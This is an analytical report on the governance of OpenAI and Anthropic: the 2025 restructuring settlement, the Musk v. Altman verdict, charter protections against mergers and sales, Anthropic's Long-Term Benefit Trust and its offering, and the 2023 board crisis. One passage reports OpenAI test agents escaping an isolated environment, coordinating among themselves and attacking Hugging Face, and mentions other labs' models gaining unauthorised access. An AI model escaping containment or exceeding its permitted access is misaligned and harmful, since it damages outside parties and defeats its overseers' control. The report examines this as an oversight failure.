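| Duty to the mission | Ranks above profit | At most, balanced against profit | The only consideration in safety and security decisions; otherwise balanced against profit |
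| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | None |
| Rights over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The attorneys general recovered part of the nonprofit's control and part of the mission's priority, but the profit caps and the reservation of AGI disappeared. The critics called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still thought it contrary to the mission. They regretted that the mission does not come first in other decisions where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

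They also doubted how much the control would mean in practice, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. A director on both boards would have to dismiss colleagues, or themselves, if the PBC neglected the mission. The attorneys general required a second nonprofit director to be separate from the PBC's board within a year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, described the new structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. He also wrote that OpenAI was better for the changes it had made after talking to the attorneys general.

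### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for the company. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. The Foundation has said it will initially commit $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society resilient to AI.

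The nonprofit's stake was larger than the 9% to 19% the press had reported in January, and far larger than the 2% it had been thought to hold. But in exchange the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes and on the level of the caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

A simplified example shows what is at stake. Let *C* be the total payout at which everyone's cap takes effect, and *V* the total that OpenAI pays out over its lifetime. Assume that under the old structure the nonprofit received 2% of everything up to *C* and all of the rest. If *V* is larger than *C*, it received

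old structure: 0.02*C* + (*V* − *C*)

new structure: 0.26*V*.

The nonprofit gets the same amount under both structures when *V* is about 1.32 times *C*. Suppose *C* is $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old structure and $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4.02 trillion under the old structure and $1.3 trillion under the new one.

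The Foundation is therefore better off than under the caps if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much worse off if it becomes an extraordinary one. OpenAI had promoted the caps for the extraordinary case, in which AGI produces enormous profits. To make up for some of the loss, the Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of further shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In the $5 trillion case, the Foundation would need to own about 80% of the company to match what the caps would have given it, and it is hard to imagine a warrant that large.

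Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the Foundation, which is supposed to slow OpenAI down when safety requires it, will earn more from the warrant if the company grows tenfold before the deadline.

### Musk v. Altman: was there a charitable trust?

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. The federal case began with 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, but the one most important to the mission survived. In it, Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holders must use for a stated charitable purpose.

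Such a trust could have protected the mission better than the certificate, which OpenAI had been able to amend in 2020. If Musk's gifts came with binding terms, OpenAI could not have escaped them by amending its own documents or moving the assets to a subsidiary. Musk said his gifts required OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI answered that Musk was not the donor. He had given through donor-advised funds, which are charities that take ownership of a gift and then accept only advice from the giver on where the money should go. He had also given through a sponsoring organisation that collected donations for OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given up all legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it. They added that gifts for a charity's general purposes do not create a trust, and that OpenAI had reported no restricted gifts in its tax filings. They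 also cited a rule from California's highest court that a person needs a definite interest in trust property to challenge its use, which a donor who has kept no right to get the property back does not have.

In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring before trial because whether a trust existed was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the founders' emails highly suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that she indicated she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from escaping the nonprofit's control if the donations had created a trust.

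In January 2026 the judge refused to decide the case without a trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear and ruled that Musk had not lost his right to sue by giving $38 million through an intermediary. Other accounts put his donations at up to $45 million. The ruling favoured donors, but it only allowed the claim to go forward.

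### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. He also wanted Altman off the board. OpenAI presented him as a competitor trying to slow it down, and Altman testified that he had worried about Musk's early attempts to gain more control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

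On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted its finding at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (The Ringer, 2026). Because the main claim failed, so did the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

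The finding rested on statutes of limitations, which set deadlines for lawsuits. The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off for the first claim, breach of charitable trust, was 5 August 2021, three years before Musk filed the federal case, and that the cut-off for unjust enrichment was 5 August 2022, two years before he filed. OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had happened before those dates.

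The history of the subsidiary made this a strong defence. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the press release announcing it. Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft's first investment became public four months later. Musk therefore knew the basic facts roughly five years before he sued.

The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms, so neither side can fairly cite the verdict as a ruling on the restructuring.

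Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, thinks such findings can rarely be appealed because the rule is usually clear (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to an expert on juries in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so an appeal would have to address the judge's own decision. If Musk won on timing, he would still have to prove that there was a trust.

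### Why small steps are hard to challenge

The verdict shows how hard it is to challenge a restructuring that takes years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to show harm, because the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, the mission ranked above profit, and the nonprofit would receive all returns above the investors' caps. By December 2024, when OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, it was too late for Musk to challenge the creation of the subsidiary. A lawsuit over only the latest step might be in time, but winning it would probably just restore the 2019 structure, which already included the subsidiary.

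Each step also changed what people compared the next one with. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees told the court, in a brief supporting Musk, that the 2019 structure was a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission. OpenAI's lawyers then quoted them to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 change had been a good one. The employees were right that the old structure was better than the December plan, but by then even OpenAI's critics were defending the arrangement that had let investors in six years earlier. The October 2025 outcome looks generous compared with the December plan, but much less so compared with the 2019 structure it replaced.

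Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned the whole sequence in 2019. But a series of honest responses to a need for money can take an organisation as far from its charter as a deliberate scheme can, so the danger for a drafter is the same.

Musk argues that the verdict sets a precedent for looting charities. His case is a poor example, because OpenAI had announced the subsidiary publicly and told him about it beforehand. He missed the deadline to sue because he waited, not because he was deceived. His complaint applies better to the public, who are supposed to benefit from the mission but could never have sued.

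The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. They had the standing that Musk had to fight for, and they obtained more in a year of negotiation than he did in court. But they stepped in only when the nonprofit was about to lose control. OpenAI's lawyers say it reported the 2019 change to California, citing an annual registration form from November 2020, 20 months after the announcement. An official has little reason to intervene after learning of a transfer from a routine form, when the business has already moved and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

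## What the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic say about mergers, sales and new shares

OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general in October 2025 left its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. How secure that control is depends on the charter of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business, and on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI that quotes the charter's main protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on an independent trust instead of a foundation.

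### What needs the Foundation's approval

The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors. Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's financial stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell that whole stake and still appoint the PBC's directors.

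Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the PBC also needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission;
3. sell material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event";
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. issue or create shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
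6. change its certificate or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Class N holder's rights.

This clause is much better drafted than the charters of Warner or The Trade Desk, which dealt mainly with amendment. Its approval requirement for asset sales also goes further than Delaware's default rule, which covers only sales of all or substantially all the assets. Because the clause includes the assets of subsidiaries, OpenAI could not avoid it by moving a business into a subsidiary and selling it from there.

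But the clause covers only a "sale", and the Stream TV case depended on whether a charter used a wider word. OpenAI might license a model to another company for many years, or put it into a joint venture in return for shares. A court could decide that neither was a sale, although either could move much of the work beyond the Foundation's control.

The exception for Class B shares lets the PBC issue them to pay for acquisitions without asking the Foundation. Issuing them wouldn't affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares, which matters when other shareholders want to remove a director.

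### A merger that keeps the Foundation and drops the mission

The PBC needs approval to "amend any provision of Article III", which contains its mission, but this requirement doesn't mention mergers. That is a weakness because the approval requirement for changes to Class N rights does mention them, in wording close to the Avatex clause, and Delaware judges tend to treat such a difference as deliberate.

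Suppose the PBC merged into an empty company that it had created, as Avatex planned to merge into Xetava. Every shareholder would receive the same shares in the new company, and the Foundation would receive new Class N stock with all its old powers. The new company's charter, however, would state a different public benefit. Three of the approvals might apply:

- The approval for amending Article III probably wouldn't, because the old article would disappear through a merger and nobody would have amended it.
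- The approval for a Deemed Liquidation Event probably wouldn't either. The memorandum does not define the term, but in the charters of companies funded by venture capital it usually means a sale of the business or a merger in which the old shareholders lose control. Here they would keep control.
- The approval for changes to Class N rights requires disproportionate harm to those rights, and the Foundation would still have all of them.

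The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions may be similarly exposed. The memorandum requires the certificate to contain this rule but does not specify which article. If the rule is outside Article III, the PBC could remove it without the Foundation's written approval unless the removal disproportionately harmed Class N rights.

This would not be simple to carry out, because the PBC's directors would have to propose the merger and the Foundation appoints them. California could also argue that a new mission violated paragraph 3, which requires the PBC's mission to be identical to the Foundation's. According to the memorandum, other documents describe the approvals in more detail, and a definition in one of them could close the gap. As quoted in the memorandum, though, the clauses protect the Foundation's own rights against a merger better than they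 protect the mission.

The memorandum doesn't mention conversion, which The Trade Desk used to move its legal home to Nevada. The words "by way of merger or otherwise" might cover a conversion, but only if it disproportionately harmed the Class N stock. The Delaware rule that extends older merger clauses to conversions doesn't apply to the PBC, because OpenAI created it in 2025.

### Giving up control voluntarily

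All six approvals last only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give up that stock. Doing so would end both the six approvals and the right to appoint directors, without an amendment or a merger.

California might not even get notice before the Foundation surrendered the stock. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces Class N rights, or a move of either body's headquarters out of California. Surrendering the stock is not an amendment, but it would arguably be a change of control. That is the natural reading, though the drafters could have removed the doubt by listing surrender separately.

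The main obstacle to a surrender is charity law. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries, and control of a leading AI company is very valuable. If they gave it up for little, the Attorney General could take them to court under the principle that required Blue Cross to pay. A surrender for a good price would be harder to challenge. The Foundation might argue that it could do more for humanity with another $100 billion than with seats on a board, and a judge would then have to put a value on control.

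The Foundation can also change its own purpose, as it did in 2020. Under paragraph 3, its mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the mission at one date. The four events that require notice do not include a later change to the Foundation's certificate.

### What 21 days' notice is worth

The notice gives the state time to act but no veto like the one it has over nonprofit hospitals. If the Attorney General objected to something OpenAI planned, he would have to persuade OpenAI or ask a court to stop it.

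Some of the memorandum's terms strengthen the attorney general's position. A notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. He can hire experts to review the transaction, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. He can also take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and a future attorney general could agree to loosen or end it.

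The agreement's terms are sometimes weaker than the public descriptions of them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Paragraph 1 makes that commitment subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission, and paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of a departure.

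### Who can remove directors, and who sits on both boards

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If votes follow shareholdings, the Foundation's 22.5% stake is too small to block such a vote. The other shareholders have 77.5% of the votes and would need about 86% of those to reach two-thirds of the total. They would have needed about 90% when the Foundation held 26%, and would need only 67% if it sold all its ordinary shares. At present they would also need Microsoft's support, because without its 23.3% they have only 54.2% of the total.

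Investors who removed a director could not choose the replacement, so they could not take over the board this way. But the threat of removal could discourage directors from putting the mission first, and every new share that the Foundation doesn't buy makes removal slightly easier.

The larger problem is still that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the PBC proposed to sell a business, most of the Foundation directors deciding whether to approve the sale would already have considered it as directors of the PBC. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

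The overlap between the two boards weakens all six approvals. An approval works as a check when the person giving it might refuse, and six votes from people who sit on both boards are enough for a majority of the Foundation's board. The Attorney General does not have this conflict, but for the most important changes he has only the right to be told.

### The first year

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The group complained in its September review that the second Foundation-only seat was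 still unfilled.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board but not the PBC's, which met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". This seems fair, because two directors out of eleven cannot block a decision, though they can ask questions that colleagues with duties to the PBC might prefer to avoid.

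The report card also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a personal stake. In one, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and another board member, Adam D'Angelo, held Cerebras shares. Such deals can move value out of a charity's business without a merger or a sale of assets. The memorandum addresses them only through conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors, and the PBC's board decides which directors count as independent.

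There is some evidence that the safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Critics of the settlement might have expected less, although OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened.

In July, OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Not For Private Gain's review describes earlier warnings. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal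 server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

These decisions concerned safety and security, the one area where the mission is supposed to override profit. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident. The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

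The incident also shows a limit on the committee's power. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but the attack happened during testing, long before any release. The memorandum extends the committee's oversight to model development, so it could have intervened, but only if somebody had reported the problem. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face disclosed it.

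OpenAI's account is more favourable. It acknowledged the failure in a report of 26 August and described more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri later pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the incident, and argued that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. Not For Private Gain confirms part of this, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

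### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. California could have brought the same claims against a company with no charitable parent. The suit does not rest on the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it.

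Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and any profits from those practices. The memorandum provides no comparable remedies, which may be one reason the state chose these laws. To win under the memorandum, the state might also have had to show that directors considered something other than the mission when they made safety decisions. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, whatever the directors considered.

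The complaint also suggests that the agreement has not kept the state well informed. Paragraph 18 entitles the Attorney General's office to quarterly meetings with senior PBC executives and to timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet the office needed subpoenas to investigate the attack, and it alleges that OpenAI answered them mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Pusateri replies that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. No court has yet decided who is right.

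The state has named the Foundation, which is responsible for guarding the mission, as a defendant, treating it as jointly responsible for the company it controls. This could make the Foundation's directors more careful. It also gives the Foundation and the PBC a shared interest in defending what happened, while the Foundation is supposed to be examining it independently.

### OpenAI's planned share offering

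OpenAI has begun the paperwork for selling shares to the public, and an offering is expected in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports. If the new shares carry a vote on directors, the PBC will need the Foundation's approval to issue them. The offering would require advance notice to California only if it came with one of the four events in paragraph 19: a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California.

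In May 2026 a coalition of campaigners asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the offering and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected those assets, according to the Economic Security Project. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the offering. This request matters most for the committee because its approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that OpenAI has not published.

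Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. This concern is realistic, since the need for money drove the changes of 2019 and 2024. OpenAI would at least be making the request openly, to officials who could refuse.

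### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, so it had no charitable assets to protect and did not need an attorney general to agree to its structure. Its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. To guard that purpose, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

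The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who advised the company, says the number of directors the Trust could elect would grow over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the increases depend on dates and the amount of money raised. The Trust can now elect a majority of the board.

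Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, since they are a separate group with no shares to protect. But they have less direct power, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of its PBC and has written approval rights, whereas the Trust elects only a majority and works mainly through those directors. Fried adds that some decisions at Anthropic need a supermajority of the board. The directors the Trust elects also have the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors.

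The Trust also needs to fill its seats to have a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but that one of those four seats had been empty since May. This left its nominees with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

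### Who can overrule the Trust

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, a supermajority of its investors could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had elected, according to a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that Gioino describes. The company's charter did not contain this power. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The power must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was not public, according to the post on LessWrong.

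Fried thinks such an override makes the arrangement workable, and he cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove and who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and a fall of more than $20 billion in Unilever's market value, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

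Fried concludes that guardians who cannot be removed may act rashly and damage their own mission. But the Ben & Jerry's case also shows that an owner can get around guardians by transferring the asset they are trying to control. The directors kept their seats and powers but still lost the decision they cared about. Making them easier to dismiss would have given Unilever a simpler way to win.

The public offering changed who holds power at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Public shareholders hold Class A stock and split the other 49.9%. Another new class, Class E, gives employees a vote on certain limited matters.

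Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the founders' share. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

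The founders cannot use the Class F share to elect the Trust's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) lists among his main findings in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would presumably contribute through their Class E votes.

If he is right, the power to override the Trust has shifted from outside investors towards insiders. That protects the mission against shareholders who want higher profits, and it suits founders who have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from inside the company. The founders run Anthropic, and the employees own shares in it and work for the founders. If they all wanted to build something that the trustees thought unsafe, they could overrule the Trust.

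### Mergers, sales and moves at Anthropic

Under Delaware's default rules for mergers, conversions and sales of the whole business, the founders' share alone can make up the shareholder majority. Class T stock has no vote on general shareholder matters, so by default the Trust could not vote on these transactions as a shareholder.

The board protects the Trust, because directors must approve each of these steps before it reaches shareholders, and the Trust elects most of the directors. A founder who wanted to merge Anthropic into a company without a Trust would need some of the Trust's directors to agree. The Trust could also remove its own directors if it saw the merger coming. It therefore has close to a veto when it keeps its majority of seats filled, but much less power when one of them is empty, as in most of 2026.

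By default, Class T stock would have a class vote on an amendment that reduced its rights but, after Warner, not on a merger that cancelled the share. The charter's wording matters more for the Trust than for an ordinary investor because the Trust's share has no economic value. If a merger paid nothing for that share, the trustees would lose only their power.

The charter in force before the offering required that the Trust receive advance notice of certain transfers, including those of a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the shares. This protection suits an AI company because its most important asset may be a file containing a trained model, which could go to another company without a merger or a sale of the whole business. OpenAI's memorandum covers such a transfer only if it counts as a sale of material assets. As with California's 21 days' notice, however, advance notice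 helps only if the guardians who receive it can act on it.

The table compares the two companies by route. The entries marked "default" give Delaware's general rule, and a charter can require more.

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the mission | Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California | Default: board and a majority of votes, of which the founders hold 50.1% |
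| Reducing the guardian's rights by amendment | Foundation's approval if the harm is disproportionate; notice to California if it is material | Default: a separate Class T vote. Before the offering, converting the stock also needed the Trust's consent |
| Merger | Foundation's approval for a Deemed Liquidation Event or disproportionate harm to Class N; notice for a change of control | Default: board and a majority of votes. Before the offering, the Trust had notice of a transfer of most shares |
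| Sale of assets | Foundation's approval if the assets are material | Default: board and a majority of votes for substantially all assets. Before the offering, the Trust had notice of a transfer of a highly capable model |
| New voting shares | Foundation's approval, except for some Class B shares | Cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% or the Trust's right to elect directors |
| Conversion or move to another state | No specific approval in the memorandum; notice if headquarters leave California | Default: board and a majority of votes |
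| Ending the guardian's role | The Foundation's board may give up Class N stock | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz |
| Terms of the guardian's private agreements | Contract on the safety committee's approval right: not disclosed | Trust agreement: not disclosed before the offering |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No agreement with an attorney general |

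## OpenAI in 2023 and Inflection in 2024: moving the staff instead of the company

Employees can carry an organisation's work elsewhere without a merger, a sale or a vote. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do this after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, and the board took him back within five days. Four months later, Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made the chatbot Pi, lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

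### Five days in November

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive at noon on Friday 17 November. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (OpenAI, 2023). All four remaining directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Greg Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company that night. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and got 10 to 15 minutes' warning, according to court filings examined by GeekWire.

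The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. According to the summary, the old board acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

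Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit gave more detail about the board's reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever also accused Altman, in his report to the board, of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. The two accounts may both be right, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety, even if no particular product worries them.

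On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., so that they could be filed on Monday morning. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including matching the shares that employees would forfeit by leaving.

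By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers, who included Sutskever, demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three: former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, Bret Taylor, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four previous directors to keep his seat.

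### Why the threat worked

The directors could lawfully have refused. Even the change of board followed the existing rules, because the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, as Taylor testified in 2026. But if the old board had refused and the staff had left, it would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it.

Suppose a director scores each outcome by how well it serves the mission: 10 if Altman goes and the staff stay, 6 if Altman returns, and 0 if the staff follow him to Microsoft. If the chance of a mass departure is *p*, then

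value of standing firm = 10(1 − *p*).

The director should give way once *p* is above 40%, because standing firm is then worth less than 6.

Microsoft's offer raised *p* because people are more likely to resign when they have another job waiting. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threats (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

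The offer probably also made a staff departure look worse for the mission. The staff wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. A director could defend this view if the staff would scatter, because the work the board distrusted would at least slow down. The view is much harder to defend if the same people would resume that work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. If scattering scores 5 instead of 0, the director should stand firm until *p* reaches 80%. Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" fits this explanation, though she did not put it in these terms.

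Microsoft was also an unusually good place for the staff to continue their work. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its earlier investments had given it a licence to OpenAI's technology and access to its know-how, which another employer could not have offered.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but signing carried little risk once most colleagues had done so. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal had derailed a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). On Monday the board was still prepared to see whether they would leave. Sutskever took the threat seriously, however, and testified that he changed sides because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

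### Microsoft's influence over the new board

Nadella testified that he had not wanted OpenAI's people to start a separate company or join others that were recruiting them. He had reason to prefer that OpenAI stay intact, because Microsoft had invested billions in it. The job offers protected Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed and made it more likely that Altman would return.

The job offers also gave Microsoft influence that its contracts did not. Under the 2019 investment, Microsoft could veto mergers and changes of structure, but it had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. On the Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives by text message. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. According to GeekWire, he testified that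 Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board had the formal right to do so, but in practice it would have found it hard to ignore a company that had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

### Inflection's deal with Microsoft

Rivals tried to recruit OpenAI's staff that week. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, posted "Come run with us!" On 19 March 2024, Suleyman left for Microsoft with his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees.

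Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the previous year at a $4 billion valuation. Its mission was to create a "personal intelligence for everyone". The company explained in *An Inflection point* that it had become a public benefit corporation because AI called for a responsible, "safety-first approach".

Microsoft agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of any legal rights over the hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*. Microsoft did not buy the company or its shares. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its technology and could license it to others. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Inflection would use this money and its own cash to pay investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in.

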